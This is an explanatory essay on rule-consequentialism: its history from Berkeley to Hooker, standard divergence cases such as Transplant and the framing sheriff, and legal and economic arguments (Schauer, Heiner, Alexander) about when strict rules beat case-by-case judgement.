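# Rule-consequentialism and the gap between the rules agents follow and the objective the rules serve

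## What rule-consequentialism says and what it means for a rule to do worse

Rule-consequentialism is the ethical theory that acts are right or wrong according to the set of moral rules that would do the most good if people generally held them, not according to the good each act does. It is one of several consequentialist theories, which all base moral assessment on consequences but differ over whether to assess acts, rules, motives or all of these. The best known of the others, act-consequentialism, assesses each act directly by its consequences. The two theories agree about most everyday conduct but disagree when a good rule requires an act that does less good than some alternative.

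Ruth has promised her neighbour Paul that she will help him clear his garage on Saturday morning. On Friday night the local food bank rings to say that two volunteers are ill. Without another volunteer, people will have to queue in the rain for an extra hour. Paul is not answering his phone, so Ruth cannot ask him to release her from the promise. He could clear the garage alone, though he would be annoyed and end up with a sore back. Nobody's life is at stake, but Ruth would do slightly more good by going to the food bank.

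"Good" here means the *objective*, what the rules are supposed to promote. Most writers take this to be well-being, added up impartially, so an hour's misery for a stranger in the queue counts as much as an hour's misery for Paul. Some also give extra weight to the worse off, which would strengthen the food bank's claim.

Ruth does not know how Saturday will go, so she has to compare *expected values*. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose keeping the promise is certain to produce 10 units of well-being. If she breaks it, there is a 70 per cent chance that Paul will not mind, which would be worth 15, and a 30 per cent chance that he will be hurt and the friendship will suffer, which would be worth only 5. The expected value of breaking it is 0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 = 12. The units are invented, and nobody could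 measure well-being this precisely. The philosopher Brad Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, sets out the same arithmetic and describes several views of where the probabilities should come from: the agent's own beliefs, the beliefs of people around her, or the evidence available at the time.

*Act-consequentialism* is the view that an act is right only if no available alternative would have better consequences. On that view, Ruth should break her promise, since doing so would produce 12 units of well-being rather than 10. *Rule-consequentialism* is the view that an act is wrong if the best code forbids it. A *code* is a set of moral rules assessed together, and the *best code* is the one whose acceptance would have the best expected consequences (some authors call it the optimific or ideal code). If the best code requires keeping promises and makes no exception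 for a gain this small, Ruth should clear the garage. The code can still make exceptions when more is at stake. Hooker's version includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, so a threat to someone's life would release Ruth from her promise, but a gain of two units of well-being would not.

Her situation is then a *divergence case*, meaning that breaking the best code would have better consequences than following it. The rule about promises is *over-inclusive* because it covers a case that its purpose does not. A rule is *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that its purpose does cover.

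The best code is defined in terms of acceptance, which differs from compliance. *Compliance* with a rule means doing what it requires, from whatever motive. Ruth complies even if she turns up only because Paul gossips. *Acceptance*, or internalisation, means having the rule as part of one's conscience, with the dispositions, feelings and expectations that go with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), which Hooker revised in 2023, traces a shift from early versions of the theory, which counted the consequences of compliance, to later ones, which count those of acceptance. The theory shifted because acceptance has effects of its own. For example, Paul can plan his Saturday around Ruth as soon as she gives her word, before she has done anything.

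Some of these effects are harmful. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker imagines people who have all internalised a single rule, to maximise the good impartially. To follow it on every occasion, they might have to care equally about everyone, and perhaps human beings can do that only by caring weakly about everyone. Such people would comply perfectly but live in a rather apathetic world, a loss that can't be measured by counting their compliant acts. Moral teaching also doesn't succeed with everyone, so anyone who works out the consequences of a code must first assume an *acceptance rate*, the share of the population that has internalised the code.

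Two more terms help separate the theories. A *criterion of rightness* states what makes an act right or wrong, and a *decision procedure* is the method an agent uses to decide what to do. Someone can hold that the best consequences make an act right and still think it foolish to look for the best consequences in every decision. Hooker's example is a choice between two cheap bicycles for riding to work. A buyer who researches the choice for months, losing forty-five minutes each working day by walking, loses more through the delay than the better bicycle could make up for. People are also often ignorant, hasty and biased in their own favour, so constant calculation seems a poor way to do good.

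Nearly all act-consequentialists accept this. They would have Ruth keep her promises as a matter of course, and when she does so and the queue stands in the rain, they would say that a good method had led her to a wrong act. Rule-consequentialists use rules both to decide what to do and to judge whether the act was right. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online introduction to the subject, defines consequentialism in a way that excludes rule-consequentialism, because the theory judges an act by its conformity to a rule and not by its own results. Whether to call the theory consequentialist is a matter of taste, but people who would have given Ruth the same advice on Friday night can still disagree about whether she acted wrongly.

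### From Berkeley to the modern version

The idea is old. Berkeley, in *Passive Obedience*, a discourse that the Irish philosopher George Berkeley published in 1712, used it to reach a political conclusion that few of its modern friends would want: subjects may never forcibly resist the supreme power, however tyrannical. (They may refuse a command that offends conscience, provided they submit to the penalty.)

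Berkeley starts from the premise that God wills the well-being of all people in all nations and ages. People could serve that end either by each doing, on every occasion, whatever seems most useful to the public, or by all observing fixed laws that by their nature tend to promote the general well-being. Berkeley raises two objections to relying on each person's judgement. First, even the best and wisest people often cannot foresee what an act will lead to, and even if they could, the calculation would take too long to be useful. Second, since each person's rule would lie "buried in his own breast", nobody could tell whether another man's perjury was a crime or a duty.

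Berkeley held that the public good should guide the framing of the rules but not everyday conduct, where "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule." He recognized that good rules sometimes bring great suffering on good people, just as gravity would still act on a prince falling from a precipice even if the welfare of a kingdom depended on his life. But he rejected letting people break the rules whenever the public good seemed to require it, because every decision would then rest on private judgement and the rules would remain in name only.

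The Stanford Encyclopedia entry calls Berkeley only "arguably" the first rule-consequentialist, and the qualification is fair. Berkeley thinks a moral rule binds us because God decrees it, and that we infer the decree from the rule's usefulness. He also allows no exceptions to moral prohibitions, no matter how much evil would result from obeying them, whereas Hooker allows exceptions to prevent disasters. *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (Hooker 2026) still discusses an argument from divine command alongside several secular ones.

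An earlier revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists John Austin (1832) and Roy Harrod (1936) among later writers often classed as rule-consequentialists. But the theory got its clear modern formulation in the 1950s, partly through a dispute about what John Stuart Mill had meant. J. O. Urmson argued in 1953 that earlier critics had misread Mill as judging each act separately by its consequences. *Interpretations of Mill's Utilitarianism* (Mabbott 1968) quotes Urmson's alternative reading, that an act is right if it accords with a moral rule, and a moral rule is correct if recognizing it promotes the greatest happiness. Whether Mill held this view remains controversial, but it is a clear statement of rule-consequentialism.

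Richard Brandt then defended the theory at length. In the obituary *Richard B. Brandt*, Hooker credits Brandt's textbook *Ethical Theory* (1959) with coining "rule-utilitarianism", the usual term for versions in which well-being is the only good that counts. The encyclopedia article *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)* describes Brandt's contribution as an "ideal moral code" theory, on which an act is right if and only if the ideal moral code for a society would not prohibit it.

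Hooker's formulation is now the standard reference. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, Hooker judges what is wrong by the code that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it. Hooker assumes acceptance by an overwhelming majority rather than everyone because a code needs rules for dealing with people who reject it. The test considers new generations so that a code of religious toleration, for example, is not rated lower merely because today's adults would have to unlearn their prejudices. It uses expected value because nobody can know which rules would turn out best. Hooker imagines a society that relaxes its rules about sex to allow more pleasure, after which an unforeseen disease spreads through the population. On Hooker's view, it would be ridiculous to blame people for failing to follow rules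 they had no way of knowing were better.

### Three ways for a rule to do worse

Critics of rule-consequentialism say that following its rules can make things worse, and defenders say that following them makes things better. Often both are right, because they are comparing the rules with different alternatives.

A rule does worse *in the single case* when the act it requires has worse consequences than the best available act. Ruth's promise does worse in this sense by two units, 10 against 12. By definition, the rule also does worse in every other divergence case. The single case is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone should give the rule up, because how often a rule misses the best act is a poor measure of how much good is lost. Hooker compares two decision procedures that each lead to a thousand acts. The first leads to 990 acts that could not be improved on and 10 disasters, while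 the second leads to a thousand acts that all fall slightly short of the best. If each disaster loses 1,000 units and each slight shortfall loses one, the first procedure loses 10,000 units in total and the second loses 1,000.

A rule does worse *over an agent's choices* when she could actually decide in some other way that would do more good in total. Suppose Ruth makes 100 promises over some years, and breaking 10 of them would be better by two units each. If she always keeps her word, she misses out on 20 units. She would gain all 20 if she weighed up each promise infallibly as it fell due. But Ruth is busy, short of facts and inclined to favour her own free time. Suppose she spots 8 of the 10, gaining 16 units, but wrongly breaks 5 other promises, losing 6 units each time. She finishes 14 units behind where the rule would have put her. Following the rule is therefore the better way for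 her to decide, even though it gives a worse result in each of the 10 divergence cases. This depends on how badly she judges. If she wrongly broke only two promises instead of five, she would finish 4 units ahead of the rule.

A rule does worse *for a community* when general acceptance of a different code would have better consequences. Suppose 1,000 people are in Ruth's position, with 100 promises each. One code requires them to keep their promises, and another lets them break a promise whenever this would do slightly more good. To isolate the effect of trust, we assume that everyone judges perfectly. The permissive code then gains 20 units per person, or 20,000 in all. But everybody knows what the code permits, so Paul now books a paid helper just in case, and so does everyone else who relies on a promise, including the great majority whose neighbours do turn up. If the community loses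 half a unit to this caution for each of the 100,000 promises, it loses 50,000 units to gain 20,000. The stricter code is therefore better for the community, although it does worse in each single case where the two codes differ.

The break-even point in this example is a fifth of a unit per promise, and philosophers disagree about whether trust would suffer even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and John Harsanyi among those who think trust would break down in a society where people decided everything by calculating the overall good. It lists Peter Singer and David Lewis among those who think it would not. The case for the strict code does not depend on Hodgson's side being right, though. If we put Ruth's ordinary errors of judgement back into the example, each person is 14 units worse off under the permissive code even before Paul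 books anyone.

The best rule for a community may not be the best rule for each person in it to follow. Hooker calls act-consequentialism individualist about decision procedures because it prescribes to each agent the procedure that would do most good if that agent had it. He calls rule-consequentialism collectivist because it selects the one procedure that would do most good if everyone had it. Suppose that Ruth were infallible and discreet, and lived among people who kept their word. She could break the right 10 promises, recover her 20 units and leave her neighbours' trust intact. The rule about promises would then do worse over her choices but still be the best rule for her community. An act-consequentialist would tell her to stop deciding by the rule, whereas a rule-consequentialist would hold that all 10 of her well-judged breaches were wrong, a verdict that critics call rule worship.

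## Identifying why a rule and its objective diverge

Whether the charge of rule worship is justified depends on the case. Philosophers have collected a few cases in which a rule and its objective diverge, and most agree about what the agent should do in each. They would follow the rule in some cases even though four more people will die, and break it in others to get some extra fish. The cases differ in why the rule and the objective diverge. Sometimes the rule protects a trust that no single act could create or destroy, and sometimes the good an act does depends on how many other people are doing the same.

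### When the rule protects trust

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, imagines a surgeon with five patients who will die today unless they get new organs. A healthy young man who comes in for a check-up has organs that would suit all five, but he refuses to give them up. The surgeon's transplants never fail, so taking the organs would kill one person and save five. Following a rule against killing patients therefore leads to four more deaths than breaking it would, but everyone to whom Thomson put the case, now known as Transplant, said that the surgeon may not operate.

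The people Thomson asked did not object to trading one life for five as such, since they all said that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five workmen and onto a track where it will kill one. Thomson adds that a surgeon who had caused the five patients' illnesses would still have to let them die, even one who had poisoned them to inherit their money and now repented.

*Act and Rule Consequentialism* (Suikkanen, 2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that the best code would forbid the operation because people would be too anxious to visit a doctor if surgeons were free to do this. Suppose a country's surgeons could save a net 400 lives a year by taking organs, but 2,000 people a year would die because they stayed away from hospitals. The ban would then save a net 1,600 lives a year. But none of those lives depends on whether this surgeon performs this one operation,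 provided nobody finds out.

The sheriff's case works in the same way. A sheriff in a small southern town does not know who committed a murder, and a lynch mob will hang five people unless the sheriff pins the crime on one. Framing someone would again save a net four lives, and again most writers think it would be wrong, even if the sheriff could get away with it. Perl (2021), in *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, takes the case from Thomson and ranks three situations. In the best, this sheriff frames somebody while all other sheriffs hold fair trials. In the next best, nobody frames anybody. In the worst, every sheriff frames people whenever discovery seems unlikely, and trust in the courts collapses as a result. One sheriff can neither destroy nor restore that trust, so this sheriff can choose only between the best situation and the next best. An act-consequentialist compares those two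 and favours framing someone, whereas a rule-consequentialist compares the next best and the worst, in which all sheriffs accept the same rule, and favours a ban on framing.

In a more ordinary example, which Suikkanen adapts from the philosopher W. D. Ross, you have promised to take your two children to the park. You could take the neighbours' three children instead, which would produce slightly more well-being overall. The rule tells you to take your own children, and Suikkanen, like Ross and Hooker, thinks you should. As in Ruth's case, the strict rule protects a general trust, which one trip to the park will hardly affect. The trip may well affect how much your own children trust you, but the total well-being already includes that effect.

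### When the result depends on what other people do

Hooker gives the clearest case of this kind. You and nine other people are on the deck of a ship when ten people fall into the sea. Each of you could easily throw one lifejacket. You throw yours, then notice that nobody else is doing anything.

If everybody on deck had accepted the best code, ten people would throw ten lifejackets and nobody would drown. A rule requiring more than one each would be harder to teach and would save no one extra, so the best code seems to require you to throw one. But not everybody on this deck has accepted the code, and a person who stops at one leaves as many as nine people to drown. Suikkanen reports that the natural reaction is that stopping at one would be wrong.

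Hooker agrees that stopping would be wrong but denies that the best code allows it. In *Variable Versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (2008), Hooker and Fletcher argue that the duty to help does not end at the share that would be enough if everyone helped. Others who could help often won't, and a rule for such situations has higher expected value if it requires willing people to keep helping, up to some limit on their total self-sacrifice. Suikkanen accepts that the more plausible versions of the theory avoid the problem because they include a rule about preventing disasters. In the lifejacket case, then, the rule and its objective diverge only under a cruder code.

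Pacifism, an example Podgorski takes from Derek Parfit in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, is harder to deal with. The rule "never use violence" looks excellent when we imagine everyone following it, because the world would be peaceful. But in a world that contains murderers, people who follow it cannot defend themselves or anyone else. How much is lost depends on the attacker. If a man is about to kill three people and you could stop him by breaking his arm, obeying the rule spares his arm but lets three people die. Most people think you should break his arm. Perl adds that even a pacifist should dislike defending pacifism by imagining that everyone follows it, because this ignores the violence that actually happens.

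Podgorski explains why rewriting the rule as "never use violence unless someone else is violent first" does not solve the problem if we test rules by supposing that everyone complies. In that world nobody is violent first, so the exception never applies, and the new rule has the same consequences as plain pacifism. So does a rule requiring people to respond to any violence by killing as many people as they can. The test ranks all three rules equally and gives no guidance to someone under attack. Hooker tests codes at a lower acceptance rate partly for this reason. Podgorski thinks this is not enough, because the problem affects any theory on which what a person should do depends on worlds that differ from ours in ways that person cannot control. Rumbold (2024), in *The ideal worlds objection*, includes one of Kant's formulas and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism among those affected.

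Suikkanen's fishing community is an example of the opposite case, where an act does good while hardly anyone does it but would be harmful if everyone did. The villagers use small nets and catch just enough for themselves. If they all bought trawlers, they would empty the sea, so the best code seems to require small nets. But one villager could use a trawler without emptying the sea and spend the extra income on the community.

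As an invented example, suppose that 100 households each catch 8 tonnes of fish a year with small nets, that a household with a trawler catches 50, and that the stock can withstand a total catch of 1,000 tonnes. If every household uses small nets, the village catches 800 tonnes. One trawler raises the total to 842 tonnes, and four raise it to 968. A fifth raises it to 1,010, and the stock starts to decline. The rule requiring small nets reduces the village's catch by 42 tonnes a year if only one household would otherwise have bought a trawler, but it protects the village's whole livelihood if all of them would have. Suikkanen judges that the first household should buy its trawler.

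### Diagnosing a new case

One way to find the cause of a divergence is to keep the agent's situation fixed and vary how many other people in the same position follow the rule. In Transplant, the operation saves a net four lives whether every other surgeon is stealing organs or none is. Other people's conduct makes no difference in the case of the promise to the children either, since the neighbours' three would enjoy the park just as much in a town full of promise-breakers. On the ship, by contrast, a second lifejacket does less good as more bystanders throw theirs. Fighting back achieves nothing if nobody attacks, and a trawler does harm once there are four others.

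The words "in the same position" are included because of the sheriff case. That case does depend on somebody's misconduct, since a town whose people had all accepted the best code would have no lynch mob. But the gain from framing an innocent person does not depend on how many other sheriffs do it, so the case belongs with Transplant.

Hooker and Fletcher draw a similar distinction between rules. Some, such as the rule against killing innocent people, seem to bind us whether or not other people accept good rules. Others seem to stop binding us when too few people accept them.

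We can try the test on a case from Holly Smith that Perl discusses. Suppose 100 factories stand beside a river, which stays healthy as long as at least 90 of them dispose of their waste elsewhere, and doing so costs money. If only 30 other factories do this, yours would spend the money for nothing, and discharging the waste seems permissible. If 95 others do, your waste would do no harm, and discharging it would again save money. Your choice affects the river's health only if exactly 89 others are keeping their waste out. The consequences favour discharging at both 30 and 95, but many people would judge the two situations differently. Perl holds that discharging is wrong when 95 others keep their waste out, because each of them could make the same excuse, and "because it's me" is no justification.

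This makes the fishing case less secure than Suikkanen suggests. The household with the trawler gains from the restraint of 99 neighbours, just as the factory gains from the restraint of 95 others. The promise to share the income with the village makes this less unfair, and fewer people would probably defend a household that kept the money. So it matters whether other people have abandoned the rule or are still making sacrifices to follow it.

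### Why neither simple policy works

| Case | What the agent loses by following the rule | Does the gain from breaking it depend on others in the same position? | Usual judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant | Four lives | No | Follow the rule |
| Sheriff | Four lives | No | Follow the rule |
| Promise to the children | A little well-being | No | Follow the rule |
| Lifejackets (cruder code) | Up to nine lives | Yes | Throw more |
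| Pacifism among the violent | Whatever the attackers destroy | Yes | Defend the victims |
| Fishing | Extra income for the village | Yes | Use the trawler, though this is open to dispute |

The size of the loss does not explain these judgements, because four lives do not justify the operation, yet some extra income is supposed to justify the trawler. A rule about preventing disasters cannot just count deaths either, since five deaths in a hospital are as much a disaster as five at sea.

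When the best code and its objective diverge, an agent who always follows the code will spare the young man in the clinic but will also stand by while murderers kill people. One who always breaks it in such cases will rescue the murderers' victims but will also frame an innocent person for the sake of the other five. Following the code except when breaking it would be better is just act-consequentialism.

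Suikkanen therefore sets two requirements for an adequate version of the theory. It must match our moral convictions about the divergence cases by explaining why we should break the code on the ship and in the fishing village but follow it in the clinic and on the way to the park. It must also give a substantial and coherent account of our reasons for following the code when we should. A list of correct verdicts would meet only the first requirement. A parent who asks why the promise matters more than the extra well-being needs a better answer than "because it's the rule", and that answer must be consistent with our having chosen the rule for the sake of well-being.

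### How much the judgements prove

Suikkanen's first requirement assumes that our convictions about cases are evidence, and Hooker assumes this too. His main argument for rule-consequentialism is that it does best at reaching *reflective equilibrium*, where our general principles and particular moral judgements support one another after we have adjusted each in the light of the other. The argument doesn't assume that we should maximise the good, so it can appeal to people who reject that premise. But it also means that judgements that conflict with the theory count against it. These judgements come from informal sources. Thomson does not say how many people gave an answer about the surgeon, and Suikkanen mostly reports what seems intuitive.

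An act-consequentialist can accept that an innocent person should be sacrificed. Lawlor (2004), in *Hooker's Ideal Code and the Sacrifice Problem*, names J. J. C. Smart as the most notable of those who may be willing to do so, though most consequentialists have wanted to avoid this conclusion. Someone who takes Smart's view will say that our horror at the operation is a useful habit that can sometimes lead us to the wrong act.

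Another reply is that the case could hardly arise as described. Hooker points out that the consequences of a violation being discovered are usually so bad that even a small chance of discovery makes the expected value negative. If news of the operation would frighten people away from hospitals and lead to 200 deaths, the expected gain is 4 − 200*p* lives, where *p* is the probability of exposure. This is positive only if *p* is below 2 per cent. The surgeon would have to hide the killing and the five transplants from nurses, relatives and record-keepers, and be more than 98 per cent sure of succeeding.

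This is a good reason for real surgeons not to operate, but it doesn't answer the original question, because we can stipulate that the secret is safe, just as Thomson stipulates that the organs always take. Act-consequentialists can then distinguish what is *subjectively* wrong, given the agent's evidence, from what is *objectively* wrong, given all the facts. On this view, surgeons and sheriffs should treat such acts as forbidden because they can't be sure of getting away with them, even though a few of these acts would be right. Perl replies that many of us think it is never obligatory to frame an innocent person. Yet the best procedure for an act-consequentialist sheriff might well allow an exception when the stakes are high enough and the risk of discovery is low enough.

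Rule-consequentialists have a similar problem, because their ban on framing people also depends on facts that could turn out differently. Perl concedes that it might be harmful if every sheriff framed people whenever the chance of detection was 10 per cent, but beneficial if they did so only when it was 2 per cent, since too few would be caught to damage trust. Perl sets this possibility aside by assuming that even the 2 per cent rule would do harm. There is some reason to accept that assumption, because if the whole community accepts a rule, people know what it permits and may stop trusting the courts even if no case comes to light.

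Lawlor raises the same doubt about organs. In an example from G. A. Cohen, the state runs a lottery in which the losers each give up an eye to someone who is blind. Giving extra weight to the worse off makes the lottery look better, since the blind are worse off than people with one eye. Parfit thought that a compulsory redistribution of eyes could be justified, and Hooker tentatively suggested that he might accept it too. Lawlor then extends the lottery to hearts and livers, taken from healthy people who have already had fairly long and full lives. Hooker answers that such a rule would be hard to teach and would make everyone uneasy. But the authorities could confine most of the unease to a few people by breeding them as donors and taking their organs only after a certain age. Lawlor claims only that it is unclear whether this would do more good than a ban. He also thinks something is wrong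 with needing a calculation to find out. Critics of act-consequentialism can make the same complaint about Hooker's theory, which may forbid the operation but makes the young man's safety depend on how anxious other people would be.

A more general puzzle is how our judgements could be evidence for a theory that depends so heavily on social facts. Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* discusses Parfit's example of a parent who can save a child from collapsing wreckage only by crushing a stranger's toe without the stranger's consent. Parfit is confident that this would be justified. But if rule-consequentialism is true, the answer depends on whether people would live better under a rule that allows such sacrifices or one that requires consent. A development economist might study that by comparing societies with different expectations, but neither Parfit nor the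 rest of us have done so.

Perl finds one possible answer in Mill, who held that humanity has spent its whole past learning what effects different kinds of action tend to have. On this view, our judgements can be reliable because our communities have slowly converged on good rules, even if none of us could explain why they are good. But our judgements are then reliable only in circumstances like those in which our communities learned the rules. Perl uses this to dismiss our reactions to stories about gremlins that punish people for having the wrong morality. We remain just as confident in those reactions, much as a pencil in a glass of water still looks bent when we know it is straight. Perl does not ultimately think Mill's answer succeeds, though rule-consequentialists need some explanation of when and why our judgements are reliable.

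If Mill's answer succeeds, it weakens Transplant as well. Communities have plenty of experience of killing and medicine, but none of surgeons who never fail and can be certain of never being caught. Our refusal to let the surgeon operate may come from a sound rule carried over into a world where it no longer serves its purpose, which is roughly what Smart would say. The ship and the violent attacker are much closer to ordinary life, since people do stand by in emergencies and attack one another. So our judgements in favour of breaking a rule when others let us down have a firmer basis than the surgeon's case gives to judgements in favour of keeping one. The trip to the park is the best evidence on the other side. Parents have been keeping and breaking such promises for a very long time, and most of us still think that the two children should get their trip, though an act-consequentialist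 may be right that we only imagine we have counted all the harm of disappointing them.

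## Choosing between a blunt rule and case-by-case judgement

Many rules give wrong answers because they are general and the cases they cover differ in ways that matter, which is a simpler reason than trust or other people's conduct. Aristotle accepted this about law. *The Unruliness of Rules* (Alces, 2003) quotes his observation that law "takes account of what happens more often", knowing that it can be in error, and is no less correct for doing so. Ruth's promises showed why a rule-consequentialist might agree, since a rule that is sometimes wrong can still do less harm than the mistakes people would make by judging each case themselves. Whether it does depends on how often they err and how much harm each error does.

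### Rules as entrenched generalisations

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer describes rules as *entrenched generalisations*. Each generalisation serves a purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets many reckless adults drive. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule is under-inclusive because it doesn't exclude bears, and over-inclusive because it excludes well-behaved guide dogs.

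A waiter who lets the guide dog in seems to assume less authority than one who turns the bear away, because nobody had announced a ban on bears. This difference matters more when a police officer or judge is correcting the rule. But Schauer warns that the impression depends on whether we think it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to fail to use it when they should.

If we treat a generalisation as *transparent*, we follow its purpose whenever the two conflict, so it is only a rule of thumb. If we *entrench* it, we take it as a reason for acting even where it serves its purpose badly. Suppose a customer wants to bring a quiet poodle into a restaurant that bans dogs. A *particularist* waiter asks only whether this dog will bother anyone. A *rule-sensitive particularist* also considers how admitting the poodle would affect the ban once other customers saw it, and then does whatever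 seems best overall. A rule-based waiter turns the poodle away without asking whether the reasons for the ban apply in this case. Schauer regards these as points along a continuum and gives sophisticated act-consequentialism as an example of rule-sensitive particularism.

Schauer admits that faithful obedience to rules will produce some unjust or "downright silly" results. But people with the power to correct silly results will sometimes misjudge what is silly. American law, for instance, forbids the police to conduct electronic surveillance without a court order, except in emergencies involving national security or organised crime. An officer might reasonably conclude that bugging a suspect outside those exceptions would stop a dangerous criminal and involve none of the usual abuses. She might be right, but Schauer is still reluctant to let her revise the rule, partly because some officers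 who reach the same conclusion will be wrong.

Schauer argues that it would be odd to prefer a procedure that makes ten mistakes in a thousand decisions to one that makes six. Giving up the better procedure after seeing one of its mistakes is like rolling a double six and concluding that twelve is a more likely total than seven. The size of the mistakes matters as well as their number, as it did for Hooker's two decision procedures.

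### When exceptions pay

Suppose that a rule covers a large number of cases, and that in a share *p* of them breaking it would be better. An agent who may make exceptions spots a true exception with probability *h* and gains *G* each time. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − *p*, the rule is right, but she has a probability *f* of a false alarm, and each mistaken breach loses *L*. Whenever she keeps to the rule she does exactly what a strict rule would have required, so only her breaches make a difference. Letting her make exceptions therefore does more good than the strict rule only if

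*p* · *h* · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *L*

An officer called Dana, for example, might have 1,000 opportunities over her career to bug somebody without a court order. Breaking the rule would be better in 50 of these cases (*p* = 0.05). Dana spots 40 of the 50 (*h* = 0.8), and each adds 10 units of well-being (*G* = 10), for a gain of 400. She also breaks the rule in 95 of the 950 cases where she shouldn't (*f* = 0.1), and each loses 10 units (*L* = 10), for a loss of 950. Averaged over all 1,000 cases, her exceptions gain 0.40 units and lose 0.95, so the strict rule is better by 0.55 units per case. A perfect judge would have found all 50 exceptions without any false alarms and beaten the rule by 0.50 units per case.

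Dana correctly identifies four in five of the true exceptions and nine in ten of the ordinary cases. But ordinary cases outnumber exceptions by 19 to 1, so she mistakes more ordinary cases for exceptions than she identifies true exceptions. Of the 135 cases she judges to be exceptions, only 40, or about 30 per cent, are.

Iris, another officer, is just as good at spotting exceptions but has a false-alarm rate of 0.02. She wrongly breaks the rule 19 times, losing 190 units, but gains 400 from the exceptions she gets right. That is a net gain of 0.21 units per case, which she would lose if she had to follow the strict rule. For an officer this good at spotting exceptions, judgement beats the strict rule as long as the false-alarm rate is below about 0.042. A colleague might well think Dana and Iris equally sensible, even though the strict rule is right only for Dana.

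The economist Ronald Heiner arrived at the same condition in 1983 while trying to explain why human behaviour is so predictable. Heiner, in *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, argued that people who can't reliably tell when an action is appropriate do better to leave it out of their repertoire, even if it would help under some rare conditions. They then behave more regularly than perfect optimisers, who would respond to every change in their circumstances. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, restates Heiner's *reliability condition* in symbols that correspond one for one to those above. Rearranged in our notation, it is

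*h* / *f* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) · (*L* / *G*)

The left side is the *reliability ratio*, which measures how much more likely the agent is to make an exception when one is justified than when one is not. The right side is the *tolerance limit*, the lowest ratio at which exceptions do more good than harm. In our example the limit is 19, so the rule should bind Dana, whose ratio is 8, but not Iris, whose ratio is 40. If true exceptions made up only 1 per cent of cases, the limit would rise to 99 and the rule should bind Iris too.

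This helps explain why a ban on killing patients should be so strict in practice. In the earlier example, a secret transplant operation saved a net four lives, but exposure would have caused 200 deaths, for a net loss of 196. If the secret would hold in one case out of a hundred, the tolerance limit is 99 × 49, or 4,851. For their judgement to do as well as the ban, surgeons would have to be almost 5,000 times as likely to operate when the secret would hold as when it wouldn't.

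An agent's reliability also depends on her evidence. Araki (1990), in *Reliability of Decision Making*, sets out Heiner's formula for combining the agent's reliability with that of her evidence. Suppose an informant reports 90 per cent of true exceptions but also reports 3 per cent of ordinary cases as exceptions. The officer breaks the rule on 90 per cent of the reports of an exception and on 3 per cent of the other reports. Informant and officer each have a reliability ratio of 30, above the limit of 19. But their combined errors lower the overall ratio to about 14.5, so the officer should follow the rule. A more detailed report might not help, since Heiner argued that richer information is also harder to interpret.

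Heiner's argument makes rules a second-best solution. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, points out that it could be criticised for justifying rules only by the effort of computation, since more competent agents would follow fewer rules and do better. That seems correct, and a rule-consequentialist can accept it, because a code that is best for people like Dana need not be best for people like Iris. Langlois adds that experts follow rules for another reason: practice has made deliberation unnecessary in routine situations, which leaves their attention free for other things.

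In a 1991 paper, Langlois and Thomas Miceli consider an alternative to both a strict rule and unaided judgement, in which an agent can use resources to find out which situation she is in. If Dana checked all 135 of her suspected exceptions and the checks never failed, she would keep her gain of 400 units and avoid every mistaken breach. This would beat the strict rule as long as each check reduced her gain by less than about 3 units. Surveillance law imposes a similar check when it requires officers to ask a court first.

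The two economists also consider a general-purpose action that does tolerably well in every situation. In one example, an action that fits the situation is worth 3 units, one that doesn't fit is worth nothing, and the general-purpose action is always worth 2. An agent should then try to fit her action to the situation only if she gets it right more than two-thirds of the time. If she is less accurate than that, the best rule for her may require the general-purpose action, which a perfect judge would never choose.

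### Alexander's gap

Now suppose a legislature has to make one rule for a police force in which a quarter of the officers are like Iris and the rest are like Dana. If everyone may make exceptions, officers like Iris gain 0.21 units per case and officers like Dana lose 0.55, for an average loss of 0.36. The strict rule is therefore better unless at least 72 per cent of the force are like Iris. The legislature can't exempt only the reliable officers if it has no way to identify them. But Iris still does more good by breaking the rule whenever she judges that she should.

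The legal theorist Larry Alexander (1991), in *The Gap*, considers this sort of conflict the central problem of rules and law. There can always be a gap between what a person has reason to do, all things considered, and what we have reason to make our rules require. The person's reasons already include any damage that a breach would do to a valuable rule, so the gap remains even for people who care about rules. Alexander gives two causes. Rule-makers are fallible but need their decisions to be final, and rule-followers are fallible and often do better with blunt rules that are easy to follow and monitor. He treats the need for finality as an instance of the need for blunt rules, because "abide by earlier decisions" is itself a blunt rule worth having.

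The gap between rules and their objective also affects punishment. Suppose that Iris, a police officer, bugs a suspect without a court order and prevents a murder, and everyone agrees that she did the right thing. Disciplining her may still do more good overall, because if the force lets her off, other officers may expect the same treatment. The force may also have good reason to require superiors to punish every breach, even if Iris's superior has good reason to overlook hers. It might then be best to punish the superior for justified leniency, and so on up the hierarchy.

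Schauer describes a similar conflict as an *asymmetry of authority*. Even if Iris should always do what she thinks best, it does not follow that the people who design her job should let her. They should also do what they think best, which may be to stop her. Alexander considers this situation highly unstable because we find it hard to punish people for doing what we admit was right.

### Attempts to close the gap

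Schauer suggests that American courts already follow rules less rigidly, an approach Schauer calls *presumptive positivism*. Judges apply a rule unless they have an especially strong reason not to. Sometimes they follow the words of a law despite an obvious drafting error. In *United States v. Locke*, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who filed on 31 December had missed a statutory deadline of "before December 31". In other cases, judges set a rule aside because the result would be too objectionable. One might object that a judge can't know whether there is a strong enough reason without considering everything, so the rule saves no effort. Schauer tentatively replies that a quick glance may be enough, with the judge looking further only if something stands out.

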